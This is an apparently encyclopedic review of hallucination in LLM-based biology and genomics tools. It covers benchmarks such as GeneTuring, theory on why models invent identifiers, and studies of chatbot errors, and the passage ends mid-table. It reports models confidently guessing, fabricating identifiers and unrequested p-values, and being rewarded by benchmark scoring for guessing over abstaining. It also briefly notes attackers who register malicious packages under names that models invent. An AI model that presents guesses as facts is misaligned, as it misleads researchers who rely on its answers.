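# Hallucination in biological and genomic tools built on large language models

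## What these tools do and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer requests by predicting the next piece of text. Biologists use LLMs such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to look up facts about genes, extract experimental results from published papers and write code for analysing data. Many of the answers are correct, but others contain a gene name, database code, chemical reaction, software package or reference that looks right but is false. Researchers call such an output a hallucination, which in its broadest sense means a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or has no support in its source. Some authors prefer "confabulation".

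These errors do harm because they resemble correct answers. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* that a user who does not notice a false answer may spend time and money on experiments with the wrong target.

### Three uses

Some users ask a model for facts they could look up in a database. GeneTuring, a test that Shang and colleagues built, has 1,600 questions in 16 modules. In one module, the model has to give a gene's official short name, or symbol, from its code in a genome database. For example, the right answer to "Convert ENSG00000182557 to official gene symbol" is SPNS3. A model may answer closed-book, using only what it learned in training, or it may have tool access, which lets it query a database, run a program or search the web first. *GeneGenie*, a question-answering system from 2026, uses tool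 access to query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI).

Literature-mining tools extract data from papers. Biologists rely on databases whose entries curators have checked against evidence, and this checking is slow. Smith, Yuan and colleagues (2024) note in *FuncFetch* that curators have worked through only about 43,000 of the more than 16 million plant entries in the protein database UniProt. Their workflow gives GPT-4 a paper and prompts it to list every enzyme of a given family, with its species, its sequence identifier, and the chemicals it consumes and produces. According to *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, a review from January 2026, the Gene Ontology Consortium and several databases for model organisms report promising results from using LLM agents for first-pass curation, though none had published a formal case study. *Enzyme Engineering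 Database (EnzEngDB)* also describes an LLM pipeline that extracted reactions from papers, with curators reviewing every output.

The third use is writing code. GeneTuring includes the request "Generate programming code to align the DNA sequence to the human genome", followed by a stretch of 100 to 150 DNA letters. Aligning a sequence means finding where it fits in the genome, and the code should report the right chromosome. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks help with coding among the most common practical uses of LLMs in the field. Its examples are routine tasks, such as filtering tables of resistance genes, merging sample records or explaining an error message.

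### Names, numbers and how a model writes them

Most of these requests involve a few naming systems. A gene symbol is a gene's official short name, such as TP53 for the gene that encodes tumor protein p53. The committee that names human genes has approved about 44,400 symbols. An Ensembl identifier is a gene's code in the European genome database Ensembl. For human genes, it consists of the letters ENSG followed by eleven digits. A SNP (single-nucleotide polymorphism) is a position in the genome where people differ by one DNA letter, and its number begins with "rs", as in rs429358 on chromosome 19. A Gene Ontology term, or GO term, is a standard phrase for what a gene's product does, which process it takes part in or where in the cell it works. Each term has its own number, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus". An enzyme–substrate pair joins an enzyme to a molecule on which it acts. Some enzymes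 need two substrates at once. For example, the BAHD acyltransferases, a family of plant enzymes that recurs in this literature, transfer a chemical group from a donor molecule to an acceptor.

In *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) distinguish the identifiers in this list that contain clues to what they name from those that are arbitrary. A gene symbol usually contains clues to the gene's name; "TP53" contains the T, the P and the 53 of tumor protein p53. The same gene's HGNC number, HGNC:11998, is arbitrary. GO numbers are too, so a person can't work one out from the meaning of the term and has to remember it or look it up.

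An LLM working closed-book does not look anything up. It splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. If asked for the number of the GO term "integrase activity", which is GO:0008907, the model produces the digits the same way it produces words, without checking the finished number against the list of numbers that exist. Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models*, avoided asking for identifiers because GPT models often made up "likely seeming" ones. They asked for terms in words and used ordinary software to find the numbers.

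When a model has access to tools, it writes a query, and a program runs the query and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt. Either way, the model still writes the final answer token by token. Ang and colleagues warn that such a system can cite a real source but apply it to the wrong organism or database release.

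### What different studies count

Hallucination has no agreed definition, in biology or elsewhere. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) surveyed papers on the subject from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined the term as confident incorrectness. It argues that many methods in that literature mostly measure how uncertain a model sounds. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) raises the question of what a technique has reduced when its inventors report 40% fewer hallucinations. The answer depends on which standard of truth the researchers used, and the biological studies used several.

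GeneTuring uses reference answers drawn mostly from public databases. Human graders first decided whether the model had understood the question, then scored its answer from 0 to 1 against the reference. A score of zero on an understood question counts as a hallucination. Answers stating that the model cannot help are not scored but counted separately, as what Shang and colleagues call "incapacity awareness" and others call abstention. This rule gives odd results for some questions. When the question asks which genes are behind a disease, the score is the share of the reference genes that the answer mentions, so a model could name every correct gene, add ten false ones and still get full marks. In the yes-or-no module on whether a gene codes for a protein, every wrong guess counts as a hallucination.

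*SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a hallucination when a model makes a statement for which no curated source holds a record. It uses multiple-choice questions about gene synonyms and chromosome locations where the correct option is "no right answer". These questions test whether a model can recognise that there is nothing to report, which GeneTuring mostly leaves out. As a general definition, this is too strict, because an empty database field may only mean that nobody has entered the result. Smith and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the BAHD enzymes with experimentally known activities are uncurated in public databases. A model that correctly described one of those enzymes would be hallucinating under this definition.

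*SciHorizon-Gene* uses a second definition when the task is to list a gene's GO terms. Huang and colleagues convert the model's wording into official GO numbers and count any phrase that fails to convert as hallucinated. Such a phrase can still be correct. In an example from Joachimiak and colleagues, a model offered "myelin sheath maintenance" where the standard analysis had "myelination". The two mean much the same, but the software could not map the model's phrase to a GO term.

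Smith and colleagues define hallucination as making up substrates and products that are not mentioned in the paper given to the model. Elsewhere they also apply the word to entries that listed human, mouse or rat enzymes although the paper was about plants and never mentioned those animals. They suspect that the model was drawing on its training data. Such an entry could be true of a human enzyme and still be a hallucination, because the paper does not support it. In GeneTuring, by contrast, only the answer matters, not its source.

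Studies of code judge hallucinations against existing software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) count as hallucinations any libraries (bundles of ready-made functions that a program can load), functions and parameters that do not exist, along with data types that contradict a library's own definitions. They exclude syntax errors, which they compare to mistakes of grammar. They contrast their definition with an earlier one by Tian and colleagues, which includes any plausible-looking code that fails to run or to meet the request. GeneTuring's coding modules are closer to that broader definition. Code that does not run scores zero, whatever the reason, but code that runs a real alignment and names the wrong chromosome scores 0.5 and is not counted as a hallucination.

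Joachimiak and colleagues use the most lenient definition of hallucination. They gave GPT-3.5 lists of genes and asked which functions the genes had in common. A term counted as a hallucination only if it described none of the genes in the list, and by that rule they found no hallucinations, although many of the terms were not statistically significant for the list as a whole. They also found that the model fabricated p-values, sometimes without being asked for them.

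These rules can give very different hallucination rates for the same set of responses. Suppose a model receives 100 requests to convert an Ensembl identifier into a gene symbol. It gives the right symbol 20 times, the symbol of another real gene 50 times and a symbol that no database lists 10 times, and it declines to answer the other 20 requests. GeneTuring's rule gives a hallucination rate of 60%. A researcher who counts only symbols that do not exist would report 10 out of 80 answers, or 12.5%. The "no right answer" rule of Huang and colleagues gives no rate, because every question has a recorded answer.

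Studies also differ in what they count. GeneTuring counts answers and FuncFetch counts extracted entries, of which one paper may yield dozens. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count whole responses, so a long script has more chances to fail than a short one. The earlier figures they quote for OpenAI's GPT-4 generation are 4% for invented packages with GPT-4 Turbo and, with GPT-4, 10% for wrongly mapped data types and 0.6% for mismatches with outside sources such as a module's imports. These figures don't contradict each other, since they measure different things. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that without a shared definition, it is exceedingly difficult to compare rates fairly across models, datasets and evaluation methods. That seems right for the biological studies, where a rate can be used to rank models within one study but comparing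 GeneTuring's percentages with FuncFetch's is not very informative.

The word has yet another meaning for models that predict the shapes of proteins, such as AlphaFold 3. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) uses it for plausible-looking structure predicted in regions that have none, rather than for false statements in text.

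### Wrong links, omissions and outdated facts

Three other errors often occur alongside hallucination, and some studies count them as hallucinations. One is a wrong link, which joins two real things that do not belong together, such as an enzyme and a substrate that appear in the same paper but in separate experiments. Smith and colleagues distinguish wrong links from hallucinations. Under GeneTuring's rule, a real gene symbol attached to the wrong Ensembl identifier is a hallucination, so the 50 wrong but real symbols in the case above raise the rate to 60%.

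An omission leaves out something that belongs in the answer. Smith and colleagues mark an entry as incomplete if, for example, it names the acceptor but not the donor. Huang and colleagues measure omissions separately, as knowledge completeness.

A model can also state a fact that was once correct but is now outdated. Some of the terms in the study by Joachimiak and colleagues had no support in the current Gene Ontology because its editors had since retired them, and the model was probably recalling an old annotation. To a user, an outdated answer is as wrong as an invented one, but the remedy is different because a model with access to a newer source could get it right.

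Precision and recall help to keep some of these errors apart. If P is the set of items that the model returned and R is the set of correct items, then

precision = |P ∩ R| / |P| and recall = |P ∩ R| / |R|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set and P ∩ R is what the two sets share. Say a paper reports ten substrates and the model returns eight, six of them correct. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Many studies merge the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.67. Omissions lower recall. Inventions and wrong links both lower precision, and the number alone cannot tell a reader which of the two occurred. It can even miss inventions altogether: Huang and colleagues drop GO phrases that fail to convert before they calculate precision, so a model could invent more terms without any loss on that measure.

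### Existence checks and match checks

Telling an invented item from a wrong link requires two checks. An existence check tests whether an identifier, package or reference exists. A match check tests whether an existing one belongs to the thing the model attached it to. For example, GO:0005634 always passes the existence check, but it passes the match check only if the model gave it for "nucleus".

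Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, show how much depends on what counts as a hallucination. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find descriptions of symptoms and physical traits in 228 abstracts and to label each with its number in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for such traits. They expected hallucinations to take the form of nonexistent numbers, found very few, and concluded that hallucination was not a problem for this task. Yet with a plain instruction, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 reached a precision of 0.41, meaning that more than half of its labels were wrong, and a recall of 0.34. It consistently tagged "Angelman's syndrome", the name of a disease that HPO does not list, with HP:0001058, the real HPO number for "Poor wound healing".

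The model almost never hallucinated by an existence check, but it was wrong more often than right by a match check. This may be partly because HPO has about 18,800 terms, many of them numbered consecutively, so an invented number has a fair chance of belonging to a real term. Groza and colleagues concede that the false labels could also count as hallucinations. Across five runs of the same instruction, precision and recall hardly changed, but only 28% of the wrong labels appeared in every run, compared with 76% of the correct ones.

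Existence checks are quick, because a program can compare thousands of identifiers with a database's list. Match checks take more work. *Annotation of biological samples data to standard ontologies* looked up the official name behind each identifier the model had given and compared it with the sample's label, because an identifier that differs from the reference answer may still be acceptable, for example if it stands for a closely related term. Somebody has to decide how closely related the terms must be, and two careful groups could decide differently.

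Neither check applies when the model gives no answer. *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)* reports a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked for the identifiers of 100 GO terms and gave 100 answers, of which three were correct. GPT-4 Turbo declined to give any. Both were nearly useless for the task, but only GPT-3.5 Turbo produced false identifiers that the user would have to weed out.

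The same two checks apply to references and software. Ang and colleagues warn that a cited paper may not exist, or may exist but not support the claim. With software, a package can pass the existence check and still be harmful. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe how an attacker who notices that models keep inventing a certain package name can publish a real package under that name containing malicious code.

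## Theory: why language models invent identifiers and gene facts

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts text, and post-training adjusts it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and their colleagues have argued that both stages contribute to hallucination. A base model will produce false statements about facts it can't infer, even if all of its training text is true. Post-training often fails to remove these errors because most tests of language models reward guessing.

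### The bound for base models

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from an ideal case. The training text consists of n documents drawn at random from some source, each with at most one fact and no errors, and the model then writes text without a prompt. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. That 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not an arbitrary fact, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell this even if it has never seen the two together.

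Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on how often such a model states something false. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n. Miscalibration, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the source. The third term compares the number of true statements of a given kind with the number of plausible false ones. It is usually tiny because the false statements far outnumber the true ones. The last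 term shrinks as the training text grows.

Facts that appear only once in the training text help estimate how much the model has never seen. Suppose someone removes a random document from the training text and looks for its fact in the rest. The search fails only if that fact appeared exactly once, so the chance of failure is the monofact rate. This rate is also a good estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of the chance that a new document from the same source will contain an unseen fact.

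A calibrated model must give unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the source. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala also show that their lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much in general. A nearly calibrated model that memorises its training facts, and otherwise picks unseen statements at random, hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate.

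This version assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for a table of genes, because once the text gives a gene's identifier, every other identifier for that gene is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to questions that each have their own right answer, and to models that can reply "I don't know". They compare answering a question with the easier task of judging whether a proposed answer is valid, when half the proposals are valid and half are random errors. Any base model can act as the judge by accepting answers whose probability it puts above a threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when answering is at least about twice its error rate when judging, less a correction for miscalibration. If the training text never mentions a gene's identifier, the judge can do no better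 than chance, which is a 50% error rate, so a calibrated model that answers will be wrong nearly every time.

For arbitrary facts, the 2025 bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

again with a probability of at least 99%. N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. W is the number of wrong answers available for a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and δ is a simpler measure of miscalibration.

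Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the probabilities of the model's likelier answers were consistently too high or consistently too low, scaling them by a common factor would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which a slight rescaling changes the penalty, so δ should be near zero once training can no longer reduce the penalty this way.

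### An example with invented numbers

Imagine a training text with 100 million statements, each giving the symbol of a gene from some species and that gene's identifier, a prefix followed by eleven digits. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Genes | Number of genes | Mentions of each | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much studied | 1 million | 80 | 80 million |
| Little studied | 4 million | 2 | 8 million |
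| Mentioned once | 12 million | 1 | 12 million |

The singleton rate is 12 million divided by 100 million, or 12%. Genes mentioned once make up 71% of all the genes in the text, but the bound divides by the number of statements. Eleven digits allow 100 billion codes, so 2/W is practically zero. The third term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is at least 10.5%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N, which is 12.1% here. If δ were 0.05, the lower bound would drop to 5.5%.

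The bound also depends on the size of the training text. With the same proportions but only 100,000 statements, the third term would be 33 percentage points, and the bound would set no minimum.

The unavoidable errors fall on genes that the text never mentions, since a model could memorise even the 12 million genes mentioned only once. The calculation assumes that users ask about genes in the same proportions as the text mentions them. A biologist who works on obscure genes would see more errors than the bound suggests, and one who asks only about TP53 would see fewer.

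### Why identifiers are a hard case

A language model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout its training text, but it can't learn a stranger's birthday that way, because the date follows no pattern. An identifier has a format that is easy to learn, but its digits are as arbitrary as a birthday, so a wrong code looks as plausible as the right one. Even if the model learns that the first five digits are usually zeros, as in ENSG00000182557, the other six allow a million possible codes.

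The error rate also depends on the number of possible answers. A random guess at an identifier is almost never right, and one at a birthday is right once in 365 tries. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a gene codes for a protein, a guess is right half the time if both answers are equally likely. In the invented example, switching to a yes-or-no question would roughly halve the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve, from 12% to 6%.

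The theory counts every wrong identifier as an error, whether it belongs to another gene or to none. It therefore predicts how often a model should give an identifier that doesn't match the gene, but not how often it should give one that doesn't exist.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but DeepSeek-V3 still guessed when Kalai and colleagues tested it in May 2025. They asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

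Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is more than abstaining earns even when p is one in a million. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when its confidence is low, as long as some of the guesses are right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

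The calculation changes if a wrong answer costs a point. A guess then earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than 50%. A model that is 60% sure of a gene symbol should answer, for an expected 0.2 points, and a model that is 30% sure should abstain, because guessing would cost it 0.4 points on average. More generally, to make guessing pay only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to state such a threshold in their instructions, rather than leaving the matter to specialised hallucination tests.

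The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much scoring contributes to hallucination in today's models. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but that most of them encourage guessing. Measuring the effect would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results.

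### Where the bound applies

The bound concerns base models, but biologists mostly use models that have been through post-training, which can worsen calibration. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, and less so afterwards. The formula gives a lower minimum hallucination rate for a less calibrated model, so a rate measured on a chatbot can neither confirm nor refute the formula.

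The theory doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable, either. A model that always abstains never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system avoids errors by giving up calibration.

Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models that search and retrieve. Their argument about guessing does, since a model still gains by guessing whenever a search fails. But the proof of the singleton bound assumes that the right answer to an unseen question can't influence what the model writes. A database query can give the model that answer, so the lower bound on errors no longer holds for any gene whose record the model can retrieve.

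The bound also doesn't cover extracting facts from a paper. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent things when it is given the source, because software could compare the output with the source and filter out the mistakes. The invented substrates that FuncFetch's developers found must therefore have another cause. Most invented references must too, because a published paper usually appears in many places, such as its authors' web pages and several indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store all the references.

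### Objections and a first test

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 theory defines truth only by what its source contains. If the source is the published literature, the theory counts a mistaken gene function as a fact when many papers repeat it, and a real function as a hallucination when nobody has published it.

Das and Srivastava also question the role of calibration. They argue that hallucination depends on whether a model produces statements that were not in its training text, which they call innovation. Under the assumptions of the 2023 theory, a model that does this will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. One of the original bounds gives no minimum hallucination rate once the training text is large enough, unless one makes a further assumption about how probable unseen facts are. Das and Srivastava derive a minimum that needs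 no such assumption and does not shrink as the text grows, so more data alone does not solve the problem. Their result makes the theory more general, but it also means that poor calibration does not prevent hallucination unless the model also stops producing new statements.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the theory. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once (the monofact rate). As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which would explain why hallucination increased more slowly than the monofact rate. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, to make the model overconfident about them, reduced hallucination by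 up to 40%.

These experiments support the direction of the theory but not its use for calculating hallucination rates. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model type and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide. They also tested language models fine-tuned on short biographies, but nobody appears to have measured how often gene identifiers occur in the training text of a commercial model.

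Missing knowledge may not explain every hallucination. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, with web search turned off, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors occurred even when the model could state the relevant facts correctly in response to separate questions. Hu and colleagues think that associations common in the training text can outweigh a decisive detail in the question. They did not test genes, but a model might similarly give a little-studied gene the function of a better-known related gene, even when it can state the correct facts separately. This would not explain a wrong identifier for a gene that was absent from the model's training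 data.

### Three predictions for biology

If the theory is right, models should make more errors on arbitrary facts than on facts they can infer. For example, they should get a gene's identifier wrong more often than its full name, which they can partly infer from the gene's symbol. Similar error rates for identifiers and full names would count against the theory if the training text mentions both equally often.

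Models should also make more errors on rarely mentioned genes than on famous ones. If a gene's identifier is expected to appear m times in the training text, the chance that it never appears is about e^(−m). That is 37% for a gene with one expected mention and less than 1% for one with five. Above five, absence from the text can explain very few errors, so the remaining errors on well-known genes must have other causes, such as the model's limited capacity.

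Access to a database should help only when the database has the record, because the model can then copy the answer. Otherwise, the model must still either guess or abstain, and it may have learned to guess from the scoring rules used in training.

None of these predictions is unique to Kalai and Vempala's theory. A model with too little capacity would also do worst on arbitrary and rarely mentioned facts, and a database would help it too. The biological tests can therefore show whether errors occur where the theory predicts, but not that singletons cause them.

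## Tests with one right answer: gene names, identifiers and locations

Databases hold the location and identifier of most known human genes, so a grader can look up the right answer to a question about either. Shang and colleagues built most of GeneTuring from such questions. The first version, from 2023, had 600 questions in 12 modules, and the 2025 version has 1,600, with 100 in each of 16 modules. The last column of this table gives the chance of a full score for a model that guesses at random among equally likely answers.

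| Module | What the model has to give | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gene name extraction | The genes and proteins that a sentence mentions | Negligible |
| Gene alias | The official symbol for a gene's alternative name | Negligible |
| Gene name conversion | The symbol for an Ensembl identifier | Negligible |
| Gene location | The chromosome that carries a gene | About 4% |
| SNP location | The chromosome that carries a SNP | About 4% |
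| Gene–SNP association | The gene linked to a SNP | Negligible |
| Protein-coding genes | Whether a gene codes for a protein | 50% |
| Gene–disease association | The genes linked to a disease | Negligible |
| Gene ontology | The GO term that a list of genes shares | Negligible |
| Transcription factor regulation | Whether a regulatory protein activates or represses a gene | 50% |
| Human DNA alignment | The chromosome that a stretch of DNA comes from | About 4% |
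| Multi-species DNA alignment | Which of seven species a stretch of DNA comes from | About 14% |
| Amino acid translation | The protein sequence that a gene's DNA encodes | Negligible |
| DNA sequence extraction | The DNA letters at a given position | Negligible |
| Two programming modules | Code that finds the chromosome or the species | Not applicable |

### Ten configurations and 48,000 answers

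Shang and colleagues tested ten configurations. Six had no web search or database tools: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o (May 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version), Google's Gemini Advanced, and two small models trained on biomedical papers, BioGPT and BioMedLM. The other four could search the web or query NCBI's databases. They list Gemini Advanced as having no web access, but they used it through Google's website, so it is less certain that it answered only from its training.

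They put each question to a model three times and kept all three answers. BioGPT and BioMedLM complete sentences rather than hold a conversation, so for these models they reworded the questions and took the three top-ranked completions. With 1,600 questions and 10 models, this produced 48,000 answers, and people scored all of them.

The study reports hallucination and abstention as shares of the questions to which a model gave a relevant reply. Accuracy is the share of all questions with an answer that scored 1 or 0.5. If a model gives irrelevant replies to 20 of 100 questions, abstains on 20, gets 40 wrong and gets 20 right, its hallucination rate is 40/80, or 50%, its abstention rate is 20/80, or 25%, and its accuracy is 20/100, or 20%. The two denominators differ for BioGPT and BioMedLM, which gave irrelevant replies to many of the questions, but not for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whose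 replies were all relevant.

Some modules give partial credit, which can hide errors. Gene alias answers are scored with the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A is the set of symbols the model gives and B is the set of correct ones. If there is one correct symbol and the model gives it along with two wrong ones, it scores 1/3. Because that score is above zero, the hallucination rate does not count the two wrong symbols.

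For an overall ranking, Shang and colleagues changed every score of zero to −1 and scored abstentions as 0. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, except that the models were not told about the penalty. On this scale, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced scored about the same, and GPT-3.5, BioGPT and BioMedLM scored lowest.

### Wrong codes and refused sequences

GPT-4o was wrong 99% of the time when given an Ensembl identifier and asked for the gene symbol. The other closed-book models also had high hallucination rates on this module. Nearly all of GPT-4o's answers on SNP locations were wrong. A random guess among the 24 human chromosomes would be right about 4% of the time, so GPT-4o seems to have had little or no usable information about where these SNPs are.

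Shang and colleagues suggest that many SNPs are rare variants that are seldom mentioned anywhere, which would explain the failure on SNP locations. The failure on Ensembl identifiers is more surprising, because those are easy to find online. But an identifier can be listed in many downloadable tables and still rarely appear next to its gene's symbol in a model's training text. OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so nobody outside the company can check this.

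GPT-4o did much better when the answer was a name that papers often repeat. *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, from January 2026, reran GeneTuring's gene–disease questions. Without tools, GPT-4o's accuracy was 56% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was 33%.

Most closed-book models also failed on DNA alignment, but often by abstaining. For example, when Gemini Advanced was asked which organism a stretch of DNA came from, it replied that the sequence was too short to tell. As a result, the DNA alignment modules had fairly low hallucination rates even though closed-book accuracy was close to zero. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate on Ensembl identifiers, but abstentions there were rare. A low hallucination rate in GeneTuring can therefore mean that a model either answers correctly or abstains, and only the accuracy figure distinguishes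 the two.

The models also seem to have abstained based on the type of question rather than how likely they were to be wrong. The user gets a warning when asking about a string of 130 DNA letters, which looks like something that needs a special program, but not when asking "Convert ENSG00000182557 to official gene symbol", which looks like a routine request with a short answer.

Amino acid translation is the exception among the sequence modules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any tools, tied with the web version of GPT-4o for the highest accuracy. The task is long but does not require arbitrary facts about the gene. A model that has learned which amino acid corresponds to each of the 64 three-letter DNA words can translate almost any gene, including sequences it has never seen.

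### What a lucky guess is worth

GeneTuring gives a full score for a right answer, whether the model had learned it or got it by chance. This hardly matters for most modules, but on the two modules with only two possible answers, the score can greatly overstate what a model has learned.

Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options for the rest. Its accuracy will be

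a = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (a − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

With two options, the formula becomes k = 2a − 1. A model that gets 75% of the protein-coding questions right may have learned only half of the answers and made up the rest. GeneTuring's rule would then give a hallucination rate of only 25%, because half of the made-up answers happened to be right. With 24 chromosomes to choose from, 75% accuracy would mean that the model had learned about 74% of the answers.

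The correction assumes that the model picks each answer equally often when it guesses. A model that always answered "activate" in the module on transcription factors would score the share of sampled pairs that are activating, which could be well above 50%. The three repeats could reveal some guessing, since a model that picks at random gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question all three times only a quarter of the time, but not if the model always guesses the same answer.

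The overall score handles this better because random guessing on a yes-or-no question earns no more on average than abstaining, and randomly guessing a chromosome earns an average of about −0.92.

### Names compared with numbers

Theory predicts more errors on arbitrary facts than on those that a model can partly infer. Pericharla and colleagues tested this by asking for both the symbols and the HGNC numbers of genes. They drew 600 genes ranging from those with very common symbols in the biomedical literature to those with rare ones, and did the same for terms from the Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology. They accepted only an exact match. These are the closed-book accuracies:

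| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene name to symbol | 79.5% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Gene name to HGNC number | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| GO term to number | 1.0% | 13.5% | 33.3% |
| HPO term to number | 0.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

GPT-4o almost never gave the right HGNC number for a gene, although it almost always gave the right symbol. It did even worse when given the number, identifying the gene from its HGNC number 0.3% of the time and the term from its HPO number in none of 600 tries. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that the reverse task is harder because authors usually write a term before its code, so a model gets more training in predicting the code from the term than the term from the code. GeneTuring's conversion module also tests conversion from code to name, which may have made it harder than the opposite task.

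The sample probably overstates the models' accuracy, because Pericharla and colleagues left out the roughly 40% to 50% of GO and HPO identifiers that never appear in the biomedical literature as annotations.

Models do better on gene symbols than on HGNC numbers, which agrees with the theory. This may be because symbols resemble names, or because they are far more common in text. In PubMed Central, an archive of full-text papers, the sampled symbols appeared about 9,300 times each on average, and the HGNC numbers about once.

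Pericharla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 600 pairs of gene symbols and names and 600 pairs of GO terms and numbers, then tested it on 600 pairs not used in this training. Its accuracy at giving a gene's name from its symbol rose from 49% to 70%, because symbols and names follow a pattern that the model could learn. Its accuracy at giving a GO term's number did not improve (1.6% before this training and 1.5% after).

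### Six free chatbots in January 2025

Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, tested the January 2025 free versions of Gemini (1.5 Flash), ChatGPT (4o Mini), Grok (2), Claude (3.5 Sonnet), Llama (3) and DeepSeek (V3). The paper came out in March 2026, when its results were already more than a year old. Forero took the right answers from established databases and conversion tools and checked them by hand.

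The hardest task was to give the Ensembl identifiers of 100 human genes from their symbols. The six chatbots averaged 5%, or about 30 right answers out of 600. They also did badly on the Ensembl identifiers of mouse genes and on Affymetrix's codes for the probes on its gene chips. An average over different tasks can hide such a failure. DeepSeek had the best average over seven tasks, 75%, but it can't have got more than 30% of the human identifiers right, because the average for all six chatbots was 5%.

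Forero reports that most of the wrong identifiers belonged to other genes and that some did not exist. This table gives some of the published examples.

| Gene in the request | Answer | What the answer is | Existence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAT1 (human) | Gemini: ENSG00000138668 | The identifier of HNRNPD | Passes |
| ZNF267 (human) | Grok: ENSG00000169194 | The identifier of IL13 | Passes |
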